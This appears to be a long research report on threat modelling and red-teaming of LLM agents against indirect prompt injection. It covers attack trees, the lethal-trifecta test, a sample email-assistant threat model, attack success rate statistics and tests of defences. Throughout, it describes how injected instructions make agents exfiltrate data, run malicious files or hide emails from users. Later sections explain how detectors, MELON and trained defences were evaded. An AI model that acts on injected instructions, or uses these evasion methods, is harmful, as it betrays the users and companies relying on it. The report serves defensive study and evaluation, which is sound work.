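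In the scenario examined most closely, a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The default setup has a risk score of 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network access leaves the score at 9, because the tool that sends messages runs outside the sandbox. Telegram also loads images automatically, so an image address containing customer data would leak the data without a click. The score falls to 3 only when the developer both restricts whom the agent can email and removes suspicious web addresses from its answers. The likelihood of a successful injection stays High throughout, because the agent's job is to read customer email.

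In another scenario, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that makes the agent run an enormous database query, which takes the booking platform down. The sandbox does not help either, because the agent needs the database to do its job. Limits on the duration and resource use of queries lower the score from 9 to 3.

The tree's most useful result is that a control lowers the likelihood of a scenario only if it covers every easy vector for at least one objective. A developer who blocks one way out and leaves another open therefore gains little. This follows from the shape of the tree, so it holds even if the individual ratings are somewhat off.

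The scores deserve less confidence because they rest on expert judgement. The drop from 9 to 3 means that the analysts changed their ratings after adding controls on paper. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which also applies attack trees to language-model systems, uses its scores mainly for ranking and comparison. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may underestimate risk when several moderate paths combine, and that a tree contains only the attacks its analyst knows about.

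Their rating of the email restriction also looks optimistic. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and a support agent must be able to email customers. If the list of permitted recipients includes all customers, the agent could put the stolen records in its reply to the attacker.

### The lethal trifecta

Drawing attack trees takes expertise that many developers lack. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) proposed a test that takes minutes. The test is whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If it has all three, an attacker can use a successful prompt injection to steal data, and Willison sees removing one of the three as the only reliable protection. He lists 17 cases of such attacks on production systems between April 2023 and June 2025, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by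 blocking the way data was sent out.

The email assistant fails the test on its mail tools alone, since the inbox is private, outsiders can write to it and the assistant can send messages. Other cases are harder to judge because data can leave in unexpected ways. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes two from 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker. Anthropic's Claude had a web tool that could not open an address the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since closed this route. Analysts therefore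 need to check both an agent's tools and the software that displays its output before concluding that the agent can't send data out.

An agent can also pass the test and still be dangerous. As Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), the trifecta covers only the theft of data. Several documented attacks needed just two of its conditions:

- A web page told Anthropic's computer-use agent to download and run a file, which put the machine under the attacker's control. This took untrusted content and an outside connection but no private data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, includes it among attacks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in 2024.
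- An injection altered the stored memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot while the user's task went ahead as normal, according to *The Devil is in the Context*. It changed private data without having to send any out.

The database attack in the OpenClaw case study, which Van hamme and colleagues rated but did not carry out, also needs no way to send data out. Some attacks need only untrusted content. For example, Rehberger's collection includes hidden instructions that made Google's assistant in Docs show scam messages to the user.

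Meta's Rule of Two, a later design rule, widens the third condition to include any change the agent can make. Willison, commenting online as simonw (2025), noted that this still leaves a gap, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without access to anything private.

### A threat model for the email assistant

MATRA's method can produce a small threat model for the email assistant. This example assumes that the assistant has its three tools, sends email without asking the employee and has no special protection against injection. The assets to protect include the company's files, the employee's mailbox and the employee's reputation as a sender. An attacker can get text into the prompt through an email or a document in the company's files. *Conartist* (2026), a system for testing agents, uses both routes by planting instructions in messages and shared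 files that the agent later reads.

A question mark in the table below marks a guess.

| Harm | Attacker | Entry point | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential file leaves the company | Unknown outsider | Email | High? | High? | 9? |
| A confidential file leaves the company | Job applicant | Document in the files | High? | Moderate? | 6? |
| Private email, such as a password reset message, reaches an attacker | Unknown outsider | Email | High? | High? | 9? |
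| Contacts receive fraudulent messages from the employee's address | Unknown outsider | Email | High? | High? | 9? |
| The employee gets a false answer, such as a wrong delivery date | Rival supplier | Email | Moderate? | High? | 6? |

The design determines the entry points, and the attacks have precedents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a prompt injection exploit that targeted a production assistant and required no click from the victim. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email agent that, once hijacked, could send fraudulent messages to the user's friends. The company would have to supply the impact ratings, because only it knows what its files contain, and even an expert can only guess the likelihoods.

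The attack tree for the first row looks like this:

```
An outsider obtains a confidential file (needs A and B)      High?

An attacker could make the model act for them by putting instructions in an email or attachment, or in a document in the company's files. The provisional rating is high for this threat overall and for the email or attachment route, and moderate for the company document route.

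B. Get the contents out                                      High?
     - the assistant emails them to the attacker             High?
     - its answer loads an image whose address holds them    Moderate?
```

Even an unskilled attacker could use the first vector under A, because anyone can send an email. A planted document rates lower because it works only if an employee's request happens to retrieve it. The image vector depends on whether the assistant's display loads outside images, which is currently a guess but which the company could check in an afternoon. The formula gives min(High, High) = High, and with a High impact the risk is 9.

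If the company lets the assistant write only to known contacts and stops its display from loading outside images, both vectors under B fall to Low for an unknown outsider, and the risk drops to 3. For a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account, the risk stays at 9, because the supplier is a known contact and the assistant has to be able to answer suppliers. The table therefore needs a separate row for a malicious supplier.

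The guess about injection could be too pessimistic for newer models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in its programming agent, Claude Code. Willison, who reported the result, wants more independent confirmation, and an email assistant is a different application. Even if the assistant's model resisted injection equally well, and the chance of success under A fell to Low, MATRA's table would still rate the likelihood as Moderate, because the attack takes so little skill, and the risk would be 6. On this scale, closing the ways out reduces risk more than a better model does, at least against strangers, though that ordering depends on the lookup table as well as on the guesses.

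### Whether analysts agree and threat models predict attacks

Conventional threat modelling does not clearly meet the first criterion for a mature security method, repeatable analysis. Scandariato and colleagues had ten teams of master's students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system, and two experts checked the results. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of the applicable types of threat. Teams found between 8 and 53 correct threats, partly because they analysed different parts of the system, but three teams that analysed the same part found 15, 38 and 53.

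Spending more time on the analysis did not help the students find more correct threats, and they seemed unaware of how many they had missed. Professionals would probably do better, but *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020), which drew on conversations with professionals, concluded that the practice as a whole was still at a low level of maturity. A more recent study of Dutch organisations, published by the country's cybersecurity centre (NCSC, 2025), found that they struggled to set the scope of the analysis, obtain documentation and follow up on the results. AI applications have therefore added new problems to a practice that was already unreliable.

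No published study appears to have had several analysts independently model the same language-model application. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it compares methods instead of people. The researchers applied three AI-specific methods to a real system that reads customers' emails and generates market reports, then checked the results against OWASP's top 10 list. Two methods identified prompt injection in every process they examined, and the third never identified it. None found supply-chain threats, improper output handling or excessive agency.

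The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to. But the omissions are serious, because nothing would have led a company using any one of these methods alone to consider excessive agency. The exercise was still worthwhile for the system's developers, one of whom called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

Automation might make the analysis more consistent, but the evidence so far is mixed. Adamov and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to generate threats. Its best result on the practice bank, which combined two configurations, covered 58 of the 63 vulnerabilities, including all ten in the AI customer support. The researchers were testing their own tool, and they did not penalise it for threats that matched no vulnerability. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar,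 Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six such tools with threat models by human novices and experts, for two systems involving biometric login. The tools were especially weak at identifying the threats that experts had found. Newer language models may do better. Changing the model can also change the result. In *PriMod4AI* (2026), a privacy tool was run on two different language models, and the agreement score between their threat lists was 0.70 for a face recognition system and 0.61 for a self-driving car, where 1 would be full agreement.

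A mature method's tests should also predict results in use. Checking this for threat models would mean collecting them before release and comparing them with the attacks that followed. No study seems to have done this for AI applications. Adamov and colleagues come closest, but they compared threats with flaws planted for practice, and real attackers may look for other flaws. Experts have foreseen the general type of attack. Greshake and colleagues described injections against email assistants in 2023, two years before the EchoLeak paper. But to estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed against its own assistant, a company has to attack that assistant.

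## Adversarial testing: methods and measures

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It can replace some of the guesses in a threat model with measurements. The email assistant's threat model lists the chance of a successful injection as "High?". The company could check this by sending the assistant injections and counting how many work.

Two papers show what adversarial testing involves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

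### From the attacker's goal to the retest

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm an attacker could cause and work backwards to ways of causing it, as MATRA does. They think this is more likely to find real risks than starting from an attack technique. For the email assistant, a tester could take the first row of the threat model, in which a confidential file leaves the company, and make it specific enough to check by counting an attack as successful only if the assistant sends one particular file to one outside address.

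The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows and controls. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who see only the text it produces. A stranger who emails the assistant may not even see the text. Testers often grant more access than a real attacker would have, because a defence should still work when the attacker knows its design. In Gray Swan's competition, participants controlled only part of one email, file or web page, but they could read the conversation leading up to it and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Their reasoning holds for access, but a more skilled attacker could succeed more often with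 the same information.

A scenario combines a user's task, a place for the attacker's text, a harmful action and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. One of the competition's 41 scenarios resembles the email assistant. The user asks for urgent messages, and a marketing email contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

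Scenarios should cover the whole application, because attackers can combine weaknesses in different parts of it. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections to discover the names of internal functions and to generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private data. In a second operation, they used a crafted video file to attack a video-processing service through an outdated component, a flaw that a test of the model alone would have missed.

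After running their attacks, testers need to judge which ones worked. This is easiest when a successful attack leaves a trace outside the model. For the email assistant, a few lines of code can check whether the file went to the address. Gray Swan's competition used such code in most scenarios, and usually also had a language model score whether the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the published attack success rate against it is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also passed the check on the final answer.

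A language model can be a poor judge of test results. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judge as well as the target, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. Microsoft's team uses automated judges for simple questions but relies on human experts in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

The testers then report each weakness, the attack that exposed it and the harm it could do. At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams repair them. For the video service, they updated the outdated component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair because a repair can introduce new risks.

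Retesting after a repair takes more than one run per attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even without a repair, an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing one run, but only a 3% chance of failing five in a row. Testers should also try new attacks, in case the repair blocks only the reported example.

### Fixed lists, human testers and automated search

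The easiest way to obtain attacks is to reuse a fixed list from earlier research. Developers can easily repeat this static test to compare versions of an application and to notice when a change brings back an old weakness. But it tends to make an application look safer than it is, because real attackers revise attacks that fail. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the particular defence it faces.

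Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share:

1. Propose: the attacker produces several candidate texts.
2. Score: the attacker tries them on the target and measures how close each came to the goal. Against the email assistant, an attempt that made it open the right file without sending it would score higher than one it ignored.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
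4. Update: the attacker uses the results to change how they produce candidates, then starts again.

A person goes through this loop informally. Software can do it with a search algorithm, in which a language model rewrites the best candidates, or with reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its own successes. Software can also use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the model's output. Gradient methods usually need access to the model's internals and can require a lot of computation. One well-known method, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find 20 tokens of attack text. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work just as well.

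Nasr and colleagues used versions of this loop to break 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. One reason for such gaps is that developers often design a defence around known attacks or train a model on them. A low success rate on similar attacks then mainly shows that the defence works against attacks its developers already knew about.

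A list of attacks also reflects the models used to develop it. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and tried them on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A tester who collected attacks only from weak models could therefore give a strong model a perfect score without trying any attack that might work on it.

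Human testers are good at finding attacks that aren't on any list. Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attacks on selected scenarios and defences. An automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours people, because more than 500 took part. It also dates from October 2025, and automated attackers built on language models have probably improved since.

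Human testing is expensive, though, and its results depend on who takes part. Gray Swan's competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with minimal changes, four of which each came from a single person. Without those four people, the competition might have found fewer weaknesses in the same models. This makes it harder for adversarial testing to meet the standard of repeatable analysis.

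Automation lets testers run more attacks. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of an attack, runs them and scores the responses. Repeated runs also let the team estimate how often a failure occurs. People still choose which risks matter and devise attacks that combine several parts of a system. Shade, a commercial tool from Gray Swan, combines automated search and reinforcement learning with insights from human testers.

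### The US government's hijacking exercise

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment that isolates the effect of better attacks. CAISI tested an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) in AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task from a user and came across text designed to make it do something harmful instead.

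This version of the model resisted the suite's existing attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it, using a random sample of the user tasks in the office environment, and tested the attacks on tasks they had held back from the same environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

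The testers held some tasks back, so the 81% success rate can't be due only to fitting the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the application. A developer who relied on the old attacks would have underestimated the success rate by 70 percentage points.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Attacks often made the agent download and run a malicious script, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. They succeeded less often at a longer task of stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. An average gives these tasks the same weight as sending a harmless email to a stranger. A company with an email assistant would want a separate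 rate for each row of its threat model.

The exercise led to larger tests of the same kind. CAISI helped analyse the data from Gray Swan's competition, where participants broke all 13 models at least once, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such competitions as a way to keep tests up to date with attackers. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which covers a model by the company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty that offered rewards for indirect prompt injections against production agents. Testing the software around a model in a real product should bring the results closer to what its users face.

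### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Testers may count individual attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the choice matters. Anthropic released this model in November 2025 and has since released newer ones.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
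|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's competition | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan's competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | Attacks | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's coding test, standard thinking | Success with 1 attempt, then with 200 | 0.7%, 17.5% |
| Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming | Success with 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |

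The coding figures come from Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its capabilities and safety tests. These rates can all be correct. The competition's 0.5% includes every participant's failed experiments, while the Agent Red Teaming benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes these attacks as "very strong".

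Counting both attempts and scenarios is more informative than counting either alone. When Anthropic tested a newer model, Opus 5, on computer-use tasks in 2026, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one scenario out of 14. A developer would respond differently if the same number of successes were spread over every scenario.

Microsoft's red team had left open how organisations should standardise their testing so that they could communicate findings clearly. A year later, other Microsoft researchers examined when two attack success rates can be compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The researchers point out that no medical researcher would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year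 survival on another. AI researchers make a similar mistake when they compare an attack that gets many tries with one that gets a single try, or use judges with different standards of success.

A confidence interval around an attack success rate covers only sampling error. Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82% for agents that call tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because participants made so many attempts, but other participants or scenarios could easily have produced a rate well outside it.

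Buyers often lack the information they need to compare models. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by mid-2026. Anthropic showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

### Repeated attempts on the same target

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

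1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 4.5 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, p was 4.7%. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, as reproduced in Willison's (2025) *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Two competing models did worse after 100 attempts, with rates of 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 87.8% for GPT-5.1.

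The likeliest explanation for the gap is that some targets are much harder than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this pattern in jailbreaks, using repeated attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the success rate rose as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose more slowly, because each request i had its own chance of success pᵢ. With n requests, the average success rate after k attempts is

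S(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Attackers break the easy targets early, which leaves mostly hard ones. Further attempts on the broken targets add nothing to the average. The Opus 4.5 figures closely match a made-up example in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the targets and no chance on the other 37%.

| Attempts | Same chance on every target | Made-up mixture | Reported for Opus 4.5 |
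|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The gap can therefore arise even if one failed attempt doesn't make the next less likely to work. Attempts on each target can be independent even though attempts across the whole benchmark are not, because a failure is evidence that the target is hard. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, since many other mixtures of easy and hard targets would fit them too, and similar attacks might also tend to fail together.

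Other tests show the same pattern. CAISI repeated its attacks on the five harmful tasks 25 times, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If the chance of success had been the same for every task, the average would have reached almost 100%. In Anthropic's coding test, the formula predicts 75% after 200 attempts, but Anthropic reported 17.5%. The attacker in that test could also refine its attacks between attempts, which should have raised the rate.

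Estimating the success rate for more attempts than anyone has made is risky. In the made-up mixture, Opus 4.5's rate would still be 63% after 1,000 attempts, because the remaining targets never give way. But they might give way very rarely. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the chances of success with a smooth distribution that leads, for a large number of attempts N, to

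success rate ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the attack, the model and the judge. A curve of this form through the figures for 10 and 100 attempts gives about 79% at 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaks. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a later study of jailbreaks, disputes that success rates follow such a clean curve. Neither study tested indirect prompt injection, so a company should be cautious about extrapolating from a small test of its email assistant.

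A test with one attempt can also rank attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Developers who prioritised defences by first-attempt success rates might start with the less dangerous attack.

"Success rate over 10 attempts" is ambiguous. It usually means the share of targets broken by at least one attempt, which suits security because an attacker often needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a jailbreak as successful only if every attempt works. This measures an attack's reliability, and the rate falls as the number of attempts grows.

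The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep retrying. A stranger attacking the email assistant may get no feedback, and a series of strange emails might attract attention. But if the company bought its assistant from a vendor, the attacker could buy the same product and practise on it in private, perhaps a thousand times, before sending the employee a single email.

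### One message sent to many assistants

An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob can send one message to many assistants. If the message has a 0.1% chance of working on each of 1,000 independent assistants, the chance that it works on at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Differences in vulnerability between assistants don't lower the attacker's chance of success here, though they do slow an attacker who keeps trying the same targets. If the average chance is still 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% or slightly more.

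Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Many of the assistants may run on the same model with similar instructions, so a message that works on one is more likely to work on the others. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that it compromises all 1,000 assistants and otherwise it compromises none. The expected number of compromised assistants is still one, the same as under independence.

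Real assistants probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The most widely effective family of attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' study worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes in wording. A success rate that looks negligible to one company may therefore be enough for an attacker, and a vendor with a million customers has more reason to worry about it than any one of them does.

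### What a test cannot show

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". If n independent attempts all fail, the test only puts a rough upper limit on the success rate, about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. The 720 failed injections in the August 2026 test of Claude Code are therefore compatible with a success rate of about 0.4%, four times the rate in the mass-mailing example. This limit applies only to attacks like those the testers tried.

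A perfect score may mean that the attacks were too weak. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. In results published in 2026, the same attack tool, Shade, broke 7 of 14 computer-use scenarios on the newer Opus 4.8, though the attacks and scenarios may have differed. Nasr and colleagues say that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and can at best report that they failed to break it.

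Since testing cannot rule out flaws, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the more modest goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This gives testers another reason to record how much effort each successful attack took. A flaw that takes an expert three weeks to exploit may be acceptable in an assistant that books restaurants, but not in one that can read merger documents.

Testers also cannot say what fraction of possible attacks they have tried, because nobody has a complete list. Gray Swan's first competition limited attackers to a single turn and one source of untrusted content, which excluded attacks that unfold over a longer conversation or combine several documents. AgentDojo's original tasks did not cover running an attacker's program, stealing data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails. When CAISI added these, it often succeeded in making the agent carry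 them out. A developer whose agent had passed the original suite would have had no evidence that it could resist these attacks.

Finally, a result applies to the version of the application that the testers attacked. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the competition's successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attacks had not been written for the newer model, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is safer. In CAISI's exercise, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted old attacks well, but it was less resistant to new ones designed for it. A model's settings can also affect the result. The competition's successful attacks worked 30% of the time on a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering and 35% on one that does not. If the vendor replaces the model behind the email assistant, the company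 can rerun its old attacks overnight, but someone still has to write new ones for the new model.

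## Defences that make attacks fail more often, and their test results

A developer whose tests find successful injections can add defences at several points between receiving an email and acting on it. The application's code can mark the email as untrusted when adding it to the prompt, or repeat the employee's request after it. The vendor can train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content. A detector can screen the email before the model reads it, and a classifier can screen any action the model requests. All of these defences depend on a trained model to treat text correctly, so they lower the attack success rate without guaranteeing that it reaches zero. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the attacker.

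### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested each of 12 defences with the attack they thought most likely to break it. Ten of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the strongest automated attack |
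|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction that software has tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case in the test |
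| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model behind an agent against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a secret test task | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one with the procedure from its original paper, and those procedures differ. They are more useful for comparing adaptive attacks with static ones against the same defence. On AgentDojo, the suite's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, the suite's static attacks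 had a reported success rate of 2%, and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing it would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day does not offer security in the sense that cryptography does. That is a fair standard for a published claim of robustness, but it is less useful to a company trying to predict whether a criminal would make the effort.

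### Marking untrusted content and repeating the request

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and an instruction about how the model should treat each. In the email assistant, the code could wrap every message in markers, and the developer could instruct the model to treat anything inside them as information. Prompt sandwiching repeats the employee's request after the messages, so that the prompt ends with the task.

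Both defences assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. But one common type of attack leaves the task in place and presents the harmful action as a step the agent must complete first. Extra emphasis on the task doesn't help here, because the harmful step appears to serve it. Human participants in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran also produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

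The researchers found no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without defensive prompts. A company may still want to use such prompts, since they take a few lines of code and seem to stop attacks copied from a list, but they are not a good reason to lower a rating in its threat model.

### Training the model to resist

A model's vendor can train the model itself to resist injected instructions. StruQ and MetaSecAlign generate tasks with instructions injected into the data, then train the model to carry out the original task anyway. After many examples, the model tends to ignore instructions that appear in the data part of the prompt.

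Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. In most attempts, it got past these defences by making its text resemble a system-level prompt. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had met the same problem years earlier. Training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored images gave little protection against new ones. They had more success when they searched for fresh attacks on the classifier throughout its training, which amounts to solving

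min_θ E_x [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, x, a) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a task, a for an attack from some set A, and L for how badly the model does on the task under that attack. E_x is the average over tasks. Training on a list replaces the maximum with a handful of old attacks. Even the full version protects only against the attacks in A. For images, researchers can define A as every change too small for a person to notice, but there is no comparable definition for misleading English.

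AI companies have begun to automate the search for new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses in its models and fix them before wide release. The company built it partly because its latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to be of much further use. An automated attacker can try far more attacks than a fixed list contains, but it provides no assurance about attacks that it never finds.

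### Detectors on incoming content

A detector is a separate classifier that reads incoming content and blocks anything it labels as an injection. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard use small BERT language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is Google's proprietary detector. Detectors are easy to adopt because a company can put one in front of any model without changing the model.

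Put simply, a detector scores a text and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. The attacker therefore needs a text that scores below the threshold and still changes what the main model does. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's score and verdict after each attempt, and it found such texts for all four detectors. Many of these texts resembled routine office procedure, with nothing openly harmful and no obvious attempt to override the user.

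Lowering the detector's threshold catches more of these texts but also blocks more legitimate mail. Detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences in the study. An employee whose assistant regularly withheld messages from the accounts department might well switch the detector off.

The search had an advantage over many real attackers because it used the detector's scores, which a stranger emailing the company cannot see. But PromptGuard is part of an open-source toolkit, so anyone can run it and see its scores. Human attackers also produced 123 successful injections against the detectors under the strictest setting.

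Two of the 12 defences try to detect injections using information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the incoming text and tells it to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If the model repeats the key, the text counts as safe. Nasr and colleagues evaded the detector with text that redefined the user's task instead of replacing it. In their trials, a model that was supposed to judge a message's sentiment classified it as spam or normal instead, and a model that was supposed to detect spam judged sentiment. The models did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

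MELON runs the agent twice. In the first run, the agent works normally and MELON records its tool calls. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent repeats any of the calls, the tool outputs probably prompted them, not the user, so MELON reports an injection. The search achieved a 76% attack success rate even when the attacker didn't know this design, because some of its texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the first run. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon found conditional instructions that told the model not to make the harmful call if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

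Adding more detectors did not stop the defence from failing. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Classifiers on outgoing actions

Defences can also screen the model's output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code. Auto mode combines detectors on incoming content, which Anthropic calls probes, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

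An action classifier has an advantage over a detector because the attacker's text can take endless forms but has to lead to an action that serves the attacker. But harmful actions can look ordinary. In the scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues, the harmful action was always close to the agent's existing task, such as marking an email as read, which an employee might also ask the assistant to do. To catch the attack, the classifier has to infer what the employee wanted, and an attacker who has misled the assistant's model about this may be able to mislead the classifier too.

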